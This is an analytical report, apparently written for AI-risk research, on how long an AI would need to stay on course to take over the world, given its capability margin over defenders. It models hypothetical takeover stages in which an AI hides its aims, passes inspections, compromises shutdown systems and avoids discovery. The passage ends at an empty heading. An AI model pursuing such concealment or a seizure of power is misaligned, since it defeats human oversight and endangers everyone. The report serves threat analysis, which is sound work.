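# Capability Margin and Required Goal Persistence in AI Takeover

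## What are capability margin and goal persistence?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain control over the world's future and humans cannot take that control back. Most writing on the subject is about how capable an AI would have to be to succeed and what could lead it to try. A further question is how long it would have to keep trying. A takeover attempt would fail if the AI lost track of its plan, changed its aims, or was replaced by a newer model before it finished.

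How long an AI must persist in a goal to take over might depend on how much more capable it is than its opposition, as two imaginary cases show. In the first, an AI already runs much of the world's computing and weaponry and could overcome all resistance in an afternoon, so it needs to stay on one course for only a few hours. In the second, an AI is only slightly stronger than the people and machines around it. It needs three years of concealed work, gathering money and computers and passing every inspection, and it must stay on course throughout, despite every update, interruption and chance of discovery. This report tests the thesis that a large enough advantage in capability cuts the persistence a takeover needs from years or months to days or hours. The rival possibility is that the advantage only shifts the need for persistence to another period, such as the years an AI spends waiting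 to become that strong.

### Takeover and decisive strategic advantage

Writers disagree about whether "loss of control" implies that humans could never recover. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) is a paper from Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. It compares definitions and finds that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves recovery open, while a statement of research priorities from Singapore refers to "no clear path to regaining control". In this report, "takeover" always means an irreversible loss of control. The point of no return is the moment after which humans can no longer prevent that loss, and it may pass before anyone notices.

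The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard term for the capability involved, "decisive strategic advantage", and in *Superintelligence* (2014) defined it as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. This matters for the thesis because a single brief act could do lasting damage without putting any AI in charge afterwards.

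An AI can also have such an advantage and never use it. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that any faction with such an advantage might hold back out of caution or moral scruple, or might try to use it and fail through bad luck.

The advantage doesn't have to belong to a single system. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) distinguishes one AI that could take over alone from several that could do so only by coordinating. It also describes a third case, in which many AI systems seek power at around the same time without coordinating, and humans lose control as the combined result. In that case, the systems may have no shared plan to persist in.

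### Capability margin

The capability margin is how far the AI's means exceed those of everyone who would resist it, including the AI systems that work for humans. It is a matter of degree, unlike a decisive strategic advantage, which is a threshold. The margin has five parts, and an AI could be far ahead on some and behind on others.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, puts rough numbers on several of these parts. He describes a "powerful AI" that he thought could arrive within a few years. It would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times, it could do in five hours what would take a person five hundred hours, or about three months of full-time work. It would plan better because it would be more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would run as millions of copies,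 able to work on separate tasks or together.

Access already granted is the easiest part to overlook. Stix and colleagues divide it into affordances, the resources and openings an AI has for affecting the world, and permissions, the authority its operators have given it to use them. An AI that already administers a company's servers does not have to break into them, so its operators have done part of the preparation for it. The last part is physical means. Amodei's powerful AI has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The response time of the physical world may still hold it back, since thinking a hundred times faster does not make a factory go up a hundred times faster.

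*Superintelligence 8* (2014), Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's sixth chapter, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that Bostrom simply assumes intelligence converts into power at a good rate. Bostrom compares a superintelligent machine beside a human to a human beside a mouse. Davis asked whether the machine might be more like an elephant beside a mouse. His objection is a good reason to keep the five parts separate, because it applies to the quality of an AI's plans but not to its access or physical means.

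The comparison has to be with all defenders because a takeover means prevailing over all of them. An AI that outwits any single engineer may still lose to a thousand engineers who have their own AI tools and can switch off a data centre. Bostrom set a similar standard. In Grace's summary, an AI has one of his "superpowers", such as hacking or strategy, only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. In the comments on an earlier post in the same series, *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a reader suggested that a project with a billion-dollar budget would not need to outproduce the whole world, because controlling a well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold gain in productivity would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries.

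Other AI systems belong on the defenders' side of the comparison if they help resist the takeover. Carlsmith argues, in the second essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, that slightly weaker systems will already exist when the first superintelligent AI arrives, and that some of them will be working on security and monitoring at the same company. But Amodei points out that AI companies share training methods, which may fail in the same way everywhere, and that a small number of hostile systems could exploit technologies that favour attack.

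Human defenders can change sides too. Commenting on the same post by Grace, Kokotajlo discussed the Spanish conquerors of the Aztec and Inca empires, who had help from local rebels. He argued that an AI would have such help too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions with the AI advising one of them. Recruiting allies widens the AI's capability margin but takes time, so an AI that gains strength this way needs a longer plan.

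A margin also differs from a lead measured in calendar time, because the same number of months can be a small margin or an overwhelming one, depending on how fast technology advances. Kokotajlo guessed that a 30-year technological lead was enough for world domination in the industrial age, and that 0.3 to 3 years might be enough if AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster.

### Goal persistence

Goal persistence means continuing to act for the same end over time, across interruptions and across copies or successors. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a framework for judging continuity in AI systems, defines it similarly, as the ability to sustain objectives through disturbances until they are completed, revised or expire. Stix and colleagues use "persistence" alone differently, to mean how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun.

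The required window is how long the AI's goal must persist for the takeover to succeed, measured in time or in number of decisions. The right unit depends on what could end the plan. An AI running at a hundred times human speed makes three months' worth of decisions in an afternoon. If its goal drifts slightly with each decision, the plan is at as much risk from drift in that afternoon as it would be over three months at human speed. If the danger is a human inspection on Friday, only calendar time matters. The hazard rate is the chance per day or per decision that something ends the plan.

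Four different demands make up persistence in a takeover.

The AI must keep to its plan while carrying it out, which Carlsmith calls execution coherence. The main threat to this is goal drift, a change over time in the goal the AI pursues. Drift can come from the material the AI is working with, from retraining, or from transferring the work to another system.

The AI must also care about results far enough ahead. Its horizon of concern is how far into the future it cares about what happens. This horizon depends on the AI's motives and can vary independently of its execution coherence. For example, an AI might care greatly about the state of the world in a century but lose track of its work within a day. Another might stay on track through a six-week project without caring about anything that happens after the deadline.

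*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) sets out the usual argument that an AI at odds with humans has an incentive to hide its objective until it can act without interference. Hiding it means telling every inspector the same false story. *AI Deception* (2025) links the ability to do that to memory, since a system with a larger memory can keep its story consistent for longer. However, concealment does not have to last for the whole takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that by the time anyone uncovers a scheming model, it could have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down.

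Finally, the plan must survive hand-offs, in which one AI run, copy or model passes it to another through notes, messages or training. Hand-offs are hard to avoid in a long plan, because individual runs end and companies replace their models. Copying the model does not guarantee that the goal carries over in a useful form. Carlsmith gives the example of copies that each want power for themselves, which makes them rivals, like clones of a ruthless egoist.

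These demands are a minimum, and an AI could take longer than it must. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a digital entity that does not die may favour restraint and plan over periods so long that humans hardly think of planning for them. What such an AI might choose is a separate question from whether a less steady AI could succeed without such patience.

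### Carlsmith's prerequisites for power-seeking

Carlsmith's 2025 essay lists three groups of conditions that an AI must meet before it seeks power in the way that worries people.

Under the agency conditions, the AI must be able to search over plans and choose between them, and its behaviour in the case at hand must come from that planning. A language model might be capable of planning and still produce its output in some other way. The AI must also consider "rogue" options, meaning plans to gain or keep power in ways its developers did not intend. Finally, it needs "adequate execution coherence", meaning that its later behaviour is coherent enough to carry out the plan it chose earlier without abandoning or undermining it for other priorities.

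The motivation conditions are that the AI cares, at least in part, about outcomes in the world, and that it has an "adequate time horizon". It must care about outcomes far enough into the future for the takeover attempt to succeed and for the AI to then use the power it gains.

The incentive condition is that going rogue must look better overall to the AI than its best alternative. In Carlsmith's account, this depends on the AI's chance of success and four attitudes: how content it is with the alternative, how much it values the power it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain it, and how much it dislikes failing.

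An early form of the thesis appears in his remarks on the time horizon. He writes that the horizon an AI needs depends on how fast it can get the power and use it, so an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers. He also expects many of the most problematic forms of power-seeking to take "a decent amount of patience", which counts against the shortest estimates of the horizon.

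He doesn't say this about execution coherence, but it follows from his definition that the coherence an AI needs also depends on the margin. An AI whose plan takes an hour needs an hour of coherence. If anything, the margin affects execution coherence more directly than it affects the time horizon, because the time horizon also covers the use of the power. An AI that could win in an afternoon, but wanted something that would take ten years to build, would need only a few hours of coherence to win. It would have to care about results ten years away to have any reason to start.

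A wide margin also makes the incentive condition easier to meet, for reasons that have little to do with time. Carlsmith notes that an AI able to take over very easily, by many different routes, can nearly ignore the risk of failure and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do. Such an AI might be more likely to try even if the attempt took years. Showing that large margins are dangerous therefore doesn't show that they shorten the required window.

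### The four stages of a takeover

The required window covers several kinds of activity, which place different demands on the AI.

| Stage | What the AI does | What it must chiefly keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Has the aim, takes no step towards it, behaves as its operators expect | The aim itself, through retraining and replacement |
| Covert preparation | Gathers access, copies, money or allies in secret | Concealment and the thread of the plan, often across hand-offs |
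| Open seizure | Acts against visible resistance | Execution under pressure |
| Consolidation | Removes the means of reversing the result and begins to use its power | Concern for the outcome after the victory |

The two middle stages come from Bostrom. In Grace's summary, his takeover scenario has four phases: researchers build an AI that grows better at improving itself, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, it prepares covertly, and it carries out its plan in the open. The AI's capability grows during the first two phases, but how much persistence they require depends on whether it already has the aim. If it does, it must keep that aim while it waits, whereas if it acquires the aim only once it is strong, the years of development don't add to the persistence required. Consolidation is on the list because Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking includes keeping power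 as well as gaining it.

Any stage can take almost no time. An AI that has already been granted enough access might skip covert preparation, and one that forms its aim on the day it acts does not wait. An estimate of "hours" may cover all four stages or only the open seizure, and these are very different claims.

### Persistence, intelligence and the ideal maximizer

Goal persistence is distinct from capability. A chess program can beat every human player without carrying any goal over from one game to the next. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists goal persistence separately from forming goals and from planning, and concludes that skill at following instructions or pursuing short-term objectives does not necessarily lead to persistence over long periods.

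In practice, capability margin and goal persistence probably rise together. Amodei writes that AI systems become more coherent over the long term as they become more capable, because longer tasks require it. The usual measure is the task time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. This measure mixes skill with persistence, because an AI that finishes a day's human work in twenty minutes has stayed on course for only twenty minutes.

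Much of the older theory avoids the problem by assuming an ideal maximizer, an agent that always takes whatever action best serves one fixed goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) starts from Bostrom's list of subgoals that would help almost any agent, which includes "goal-content integrity", the protection of one's present goals against change. An ideal maximizer would protect its goal as carefully for a century as for an hour. It would still benefit from a short window, because humans might catch it, but it would not have to worry about drift. The thesis applies most strongly to agents that fall short of this ideal.

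Amodei reports that current AI models do not focus single-mindedly on one narrow goal and that they inherit a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He still expects some fraction of their unwanted behaviours to be coherent, focused and persistent, and he thinks that is enough for concern.

Persistence can also come from outside the AI's motives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces it to ordinary design choices such as memory and scheduled execution. It also attributes persistence to institutions that depend on a process and so keep it going, even when no single copy of the model runs continuously. For example, a company that restarts an agent every morning with the previous day's notes is supplying some of the persistence.

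## Why would a larger margin shorten the time an AI must stay on course?

A more capable AI might think faster, find a plan with fewer steps, or start with access that a weaker AI would have to work for. All of these shorten a takeover, but some protect the AI's goal better than others. A formula shows the difference, though both the formula and the figures in the worked example are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities for a takeover plan.

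### A formula for the required window

Suppose a plan consists of S decisions in sequence, each depending on the one before, and the AI makes v decisions a day. The plan also includes D days of delay that thinking cannot shorten, such as the time a machine takes to arrive. The required window, in days, is

T = S/v + D

Adding the two terms assumes that the AI cannot work on later decisions during the delays. If it can, the window is shorter, but still at least as long as the larger term.

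S counts only the longest chain of dependent decisions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page from a research organisation that tests AI systems, similarly treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them. Extra copies of an AI therefore shorten the window only where parts of the plan can run at the same time.

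The plan faces two kinds of hazard. Each decision carries a small chance, a, that the goal drifts, for instance because the AI comes to treat an intermediate aim as the final one. Each day also carries a chance, b, of an event such as retraining, replacement or discovery, regardless of how much the AI does. Discovery is included because it ends the plan, even though it leaves the goal unchanged.

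The goal survives one decision with probability 1 − a. It survives S decisions with probability (1 − a) to the power S, which for small a is very close to exp(−aS), where exp(−x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x. The same reasoning gives exp(−bT) for the days. If the hazards are independent, the chance that the goal holds to the end is the product of the two:

P = exp(−aS − bT)

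In this example, a is 1 in 20,000 per decision and b is 1 in 180 per day. An AI with a narrow margin must make 10,000 decisions at 50 a day, which takes 200 days. Delays add another 165 days, so the plan takes a year. Each row below widens the margin one step further.

| Case | Decisions (S) | Decisions per day (v) | Delay in days (D) | Window (T) | Chance the goal holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
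| Narrow margin | 10,000 | 50 | 165 | 365 days | 8% |
| Ten times the speed | 10,000 | 500 | 165 | 185 days | 22% |
| Short delays as well | 10,000 | 500 | 5 | 25 days | 53% |
| A tenth of the decisions as well | 1,000 | 500 | 5 | 7 days | 91% |

Faster thinking alone helps little. An AI that thought infinitely fast would still have to wait out the 165 days of delay, and its chance of staying on course would rise only to 24%. Removing the delay too would raise that chance to at most 61%, because drift would still build up over 10,000 decisions.

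A better plan reduces the persistence a takeover requires more than higher speed does, even when both make the takeover equally short. If the AI in the first row kept its original speed but needed only 1,000 decisions, its plan would take 185 days, the same as with ten times the speed, but its goal would hold with a probability of 34% instead of 22%.

Prior access reduces both S and D, because the AI doesn't have to wait for permission or make the decisions needed to get it.

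How much a larger margin helps therefore depends on which hazard is greater. If only the daily hazard existed, the chances in the four rows would be 13%, 36%, 87% and 96%, so speed would matter a great deal. An ideal maximizer would be in this situation because it never drifts but can still be caught. If only the hazard per decision existed, the chances in the first three rows would all be 61%, and only a shorter plan would improve them.

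Present AI systems already gain time in both ways. According to METR, they typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, partly because they work faster but largely because they take fewer actions. For example, they often write in one go a program that a person would build up by trial and error.

### The half-life a goal would need

The formula can also run backwards, from the length of a plan to the steadiness it requires. With only the daily hazard, a goal has a half-life, the time after which the chance that it still holds has fallen to one half. At 1 in 180 per day, the half-life is about 125 days. For a goal to last through a window T with probability P, the half-life H must be

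H = T × ln(0.5) / ln(P)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 90% chance, H is about 6.6 times T. A one-year plan then needs a goal with a half-life of about six and a half years, while a two-day plan needs a half-life of about 13 days. For a 99% chance the factor is 69, so the one-year plan needs 69 years and the two-day plan about four and a half months.

The time an AI's goals must last is a fixed multiple of the plan's length, so a shorter plan requires proportionally less persistence. An AI whose goals typically last a few weeks could not be relied on to finish a year-long plan, but it would be fairly reliable for one that takes a weekend.

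The 90% threshold is arbitrary. An AI that greatly dislikes failure might want more certainty before starting, while one with little to lose might accept even odds, which require a half-life only as long as the window. Defenders have reason to worry about much lower probabilities. A goal with a half-life of 110 days has a 10% chance of lasting a year, and few people would consider a 10% chance of a completed takeover safe.

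The same rule applies if drift builds up per decision. For the goal to have a 90% chance of lasting through a plan with 10,000 decisions, its half-life must be about 66,000 decisions, however quickly the AI makes them.

### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

There is some evidence on whether the convenient assumption of a constant hazard fits AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and used the results to estimate each agent's task time horizon at a 50% success rate.

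In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed that these results follow from a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is then its half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord suggested that long tasks might be chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

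An agent that writes a faulty program has failed at its task without changing its goal, so goal drift accounts for only part of the hazard that Ord describes. That hazard is also measured over human working time, which is closer to the number of decisions than to calendar days. For takeovers, the results are therefore informative about the hazard per decision, but not about the chance per day of retraining or discovery.

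Ord's model also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But across models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% lengths were a sixth to a quarter of the 50% lengths, so agents were failing at short tasks more often than a constant hazard rate would imply.

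In February 2026, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted the same kind of data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that determines how the hazard changes during a task. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The analysis estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

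A hazard that falls over time would change the half-life calculation considerably. With k at 0.6, an agent would need a median lifetime of about 23 times T to have a 90% chance of holding a goal through a window T, compared with 6.6 times T under a constant hazard. This is because the risk is highest early on, and even a short plan has to pass through that period. However, an agent attempting a plan ten times as long as its median lifetime would succeed about 6% of the time instead of 0.1%.

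However, the apparent decline may reflect the difficulty of longer tasks rather than anything that happens during them. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, like the rating of an opponent in chess. In the simplest version, an agent with a one-hour horizon has a one-in-five chance of completing a four-hour task, the same chance a player has of beating an opponent four times as strong. On this view, an agent may fail at a long task because it cannot do the hard part, in which case staying on course for longer would not help.

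Zhao (2026) proved more generally in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length cannot establish that the hazard falls within a task. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of failing in each hour on half of all tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It will complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 48.5% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard across all tasks would predict 42% for two-hour tasks. The hazard appears to fall with task length, although it is constant within every task.

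Repeating the same task avoids part of the problem. If the hazard is constant, the chance of succeeding at a one-hour task twice in a row equals the chance of completing a single two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, two one-hour attempts are more likely to succeed than one two-hour attempt, so the single task with the same chance of success as the pair is shorter than two hours. Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data. Among the leading models, the single task that matched two attempts was typically only about 1.3 times as long as the repeated task in one release and 1.4 times as long in the other.

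No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older release, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard for five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The newer release gave weaker support, with no leading model showing a clear rise when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually been timed on. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short task that goes on for longer. If long tasks are disproportionately difficult for AI, that would also make the hazard appear to rise.

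Controlled experiments avoid some of this ambiguity because they vary the number of steps directly. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models artificial tasks such as keeping account balances through a series of transactions. A constant failure rate per step fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Within long runs, however, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The models were old and mostly small, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

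Mittal found that success fell at about the same rate whether the models received the operations one by one or all in a single prompt. Cutting the text they carried from step to step made success fall faster. This suggests that the number of dependent steps caused the decline, rather than the back-and-forth of the conversation or the length of the text. In that setting, at least, the important hazard was the hazard per decision, and working faster would not have reduced it.

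Another test had mixed results. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that one model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 22% of long tasks when its performance on short tasks implied 33%, and attributes such shortfalls to agents persisting in their errors. But all ten models together averaged 50.5% on long tasks, while applying the same rule to their average on short tasks gives only 34%. Averaging different models together can produce some of this difference, as in Zhao's argument about tasks.

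A constant hazard remains a reasonable default for a rough calculation, mainly because some evidence suggests that the hazard rises and some suggests that it falls. The greatest uncertainty is at high reliability. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty tasks among them. Ord notes that two curves fit the existing data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

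### Noticing and repairing errors

The formula assumes that the first drift ends the plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same simplification to show how small gains in accuracy allow an AI to complete much longer tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p and no error is repaired, an AI has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases that number from 69 to 693.

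Their experiments then showed that the assumption of constant accuracy was wrong for many models. They asked models to keep a running sum and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models did no better. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. A rising hazard may therefore result from a particular way of running AI systems, and changing the method can remove it.

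Repairing errors can matter more than avoiding them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative calculation in which a run is either clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of returning to the clean state, about 60% survive.

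Real agents often miss chances to correct their mistakes. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents worked together. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the mistake appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures don't measure how often agents repair their mistakes, because the sample excludes every run that an agent rescued. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) covers 2,620 runs in which people marked the first mistake, and reports that current models could not reliably find it.

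Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent never abandoned its goal but still failed. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and those two ruined the attempt.

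A more optimistic result comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used AI models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and therefore just over a million moves. For each move, the system asked a model repeatedly until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right one with probability

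pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If p is 99%, a lead of three votes cuts the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in a million, but the chance of completing every move would still be only about 34%. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99%. A small amount of extra checking can thus overcome the exponential decline, provided that the errors are independent and the right answer is more likely than any wrong one.

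A takeover plan offers fewer opportunities for this kind of checking, because many decisions in a long plan lack the definite right answer that each move in the puzzle has. Goal drift is even harder to repair, because an AI whose goal has changed will judge any correction by the new goal. It would need a record of the old goal and some reason to return to it. Repeated checks also take time and leave traces, although a fast AI could probably spare the time.

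### Copies that drift together or separately

The formula so far describes a single line of decisions. If an AI runs as many copies, the chance of success also depends on how their drift is related and how many of them the plan needs. Suppose ten copies each have the 53% chance from the third row of the table. If they drift independently and any one of them can finish the plan, the chance of success is more than 99.9%. If all ten must stay on course, perhaps because one that drifted would reveal the plan, the chance falls to about 0.2%. If they all drift together, the chance is 53% in either case.

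Copies of the same model tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that in 83% of cases in METR's repeated runs, all of an AI's attempts at a given task had the same outcome. If the runs had been independent, with success depending only on the AI and the length of the task, the figure would have been about 60%. For example, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting around two hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

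This result is better evidence of shared abilities than of shared drift. If a model cannot solve a problem, all its copies will fail on it, even if each pursues the goal perfectly. But it also counts against assuming that copies are independent, and voting among them helps least where they share a weakness. If they read the same misleading note or go through the same retraining, their goals could change in the same way, and a vote would confirm the new goal.

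### When the margin changes the hazards

The worked example widens the margin while keeping both hazards fixed. In practice they might move with it, in either direction.

A more capable AI may drift less with each decision, as the models that reasoned before answering did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. A larger margin would then both shorten the time the AI must stay on course and make its goal more stable. This would make the thesis hard to test by observation, because the AI systems with the most persistent goals would also be the ones that needed that persistence least.

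Gaining capability could also change the AI's goal, particularly if the AI gains it through retraining or by building a successor. *Can the AI afford to wait?* considers an AI that accepts small changes in its goal in exchange for greater ability. Each change may look acceptable on its own, but the AI judges each new one by a goal that the previous ones have already altered, so a series of small changes can leave it with a very different goal. This risk applies even to an AI that never considers acting early to avoid it.

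Speed can also increase the risk of discovery, because intense activity may attract attention that a slower plan would avoid. If working ten times as fast doubled the daily hazard in the example, from 1 in 180 to 1 in 90, the chance of success would be 8%, the same as before the speed-up. The formula's daily hazard suits a scheduled inspection, but the risk of an intrusion triggering an alarm depends on what the AI does. That risk should be counted with the AI's decisions, and acting faster makes it arrive sooner without reducing it.

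## How short could a takeover be?

In the worked example, even an AI that thought infinitely fast would need 165 days to take over, because its plan included that much delay. An AI could take over in days or hours only if it brought the delay, D, close to zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, expect a far more intelligent AI to avoid most of the delays that people would face. Critics, including a former army officer, a physicist and a hardware engineer, reply that the speed of factories, ships and institutions doesn't depend on how intelligent the AI is.

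The two sides are often discussing different stages of a takeover. Yudkowsky and MIRI mostly mean the open seizure of power, while the critics are mostly concerned with what an AI would have to build or acquire beforehand. Both could be right about an AI that prepared for five years and then took over in an afternoon.

### MIRI's argument for a rapid victory

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) pictures a superintelligent AI as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Every week they would do nearly two hundred years' worth of thinking. MIRI expects such an AI to win through better technology, as a 21st-century army would against an 11th-century one. MIRI's assumed speed is a hundred times the top of Amodei's range. At his top speed, a week would contain only about two years of thinking, so part of the disagreement over how fast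 an AI could win is about how large its margin would be.

The argument assumes that such an AI would find ways to win that people could not foresee. MIRI compares it to Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat, though its opponents can't predict which moves it will make. Real life offers far more options than chess, so people who had prepared for a hundred methods of attack might have covered only a small fraction of those available. The AI could also pursue many methods at once, and only one would have to succeed. If so, the delay before a takeover would depend on the quickest workable method, which may be much faster than any that people have thought of.

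MIRI also argues that the AI could develop new technology with few trials. It concedes that development usually requires testing, and that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times faster would not necessarily invent things 10,000 times faster, just as a car that is 100 times faster does not make a shopping trip 100 times shorter. But some designers need fewer tests than others. Software developers at Google test several designs a day because tests are cheap, while the designers of space probes plan carefully and run simulations so that they need only a few slow, expensive tests. An AI thinking 10,000 times faster than a person could do 27 years' worth of human thinking during a one-day test, so it would have reason to develop everything the way people develop space probes.

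The AI could shorten each test as well, and MIRI expects it to favour very small machines because they can run experiments and build copies of themselves much faster than human-sized equipment can. Suppose a new technology takes 40 tests of five days each, or 200 days in all. A designer who needed only four tests would finish in 20 days, or in two days if the machines were small enough to test in half a day.

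Machines that copy themselves would also shorten production. MIRI thinks people underestimate how few doublings it takes for something undetectable to be everywhere. Forty doublings turn one gram into about a million tonnes. At one doubling a day that takes 40 days, and at one an hour it takes less than two days. At one a year, which would be fast for an ordinary factory building more factories, it takes 40 years. The time needed therefore depends almost entirely on the doubling time, which an AI could shorten through better design but could not choose freely.

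Finally, the AI could use machines and people already in place instead of starting from nothing. MIRI expects it to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike decisively. An indispensable AI already has people carrying out its suggestions and equipment running on its instructions. Similarly, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a hostile AI hides its aims until it is nearly certain to win once it strikes openly.

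This last premise is awkward for the thesis, because an AI that waits until victory is nearly certain shortens the open seizure by doing the work at an earlier stage.

Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI calculates how long a takeover would take. *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, observes that he gave no timeline for humanity's destruction and only implied that it would be rapid. MIRI thinks that if an AI rapidly built up self-replicating machinery, the waste and heat could make the Earth uninhabitable "within a few months", which is the closest its essay comes to giving a figure.

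### Does a cleverer opponent win sooner?

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Shahin Kaveh (2026) accepts that a machine could surpass the best humans and could have the wrong goals. He complains that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs to how everyone dies. He also rejects the comparison with chess, where a player can be certain that a smarter opponent will find some way to win. In the physical world, he argues, there may be no fast way to do what a smarter machine wants.

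The comparison with chess has another weakness for MIRI's argument. A stronger program wins more reliably, but it cannot deliver checkmate in fewer moves than the position allows, and a competent human can usually make the game last for dozens of moves. Even if Stockfish is a good model of a superintelligent AI, the comparison mainly supports the claim that the AI would win, and offers little evidence about how soon.

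Kaveh's main physical objection is that building a machine civilisation would mean moving enormous amounts of material around the world, which takes a long time. This is a strong objection to the scenarios he criticises, in which AI kills nearly everyone and replaces human industry within a few years. It is weaker against takeover in general, because much of the material could be moved after humans had permanently lost control. How much would have to be moved before then depends on whether the AI still needs people to keep its computers running.

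He also argues that someone would notice the preparations for any coordinated worldwide operation. In the formula, this raises the daily hazard rather than the delay, since each extra week of preparation gives inspectors another chance to question a shipment. An AI that already managed purchasing and transport for thousands of companies could hide its preparations among ordinary orders, but it would be relying on access that people had given it. Greater intelligence without that access would help much less.

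Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, makes a more general objection in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026). He grants that no single obstacle to a military takeover is insurmountable, but argues that an AI would have to overcome many of them and that the chance of overcoming them all is small. MIRI, however, claims that only one of many attempts must succeed, which would make a takeover more likely.

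Both can be right about the same situation, as an invented example shows. If a route has five obstacles and the AI has an even chance of overcoming each, the route succeeds about 3% of the time. With ten independent routes, the AI would have a 27% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all ten shared four of their five obstacles, the chance would be only about 6%. The dispute is therefore about how many obstacles the routes share. Many routes would share the kind of obstacles Steckler describes, such as the number of soldiers and the slow pace of manufacturing.

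In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith observes that classic analyses of AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily by many different paths. An estimate that a takeover could take only hours depends on this assumption even more, because it requires the AI to have at least one path that is both likely to work and free of long delays.

### Tests, parts and shipping

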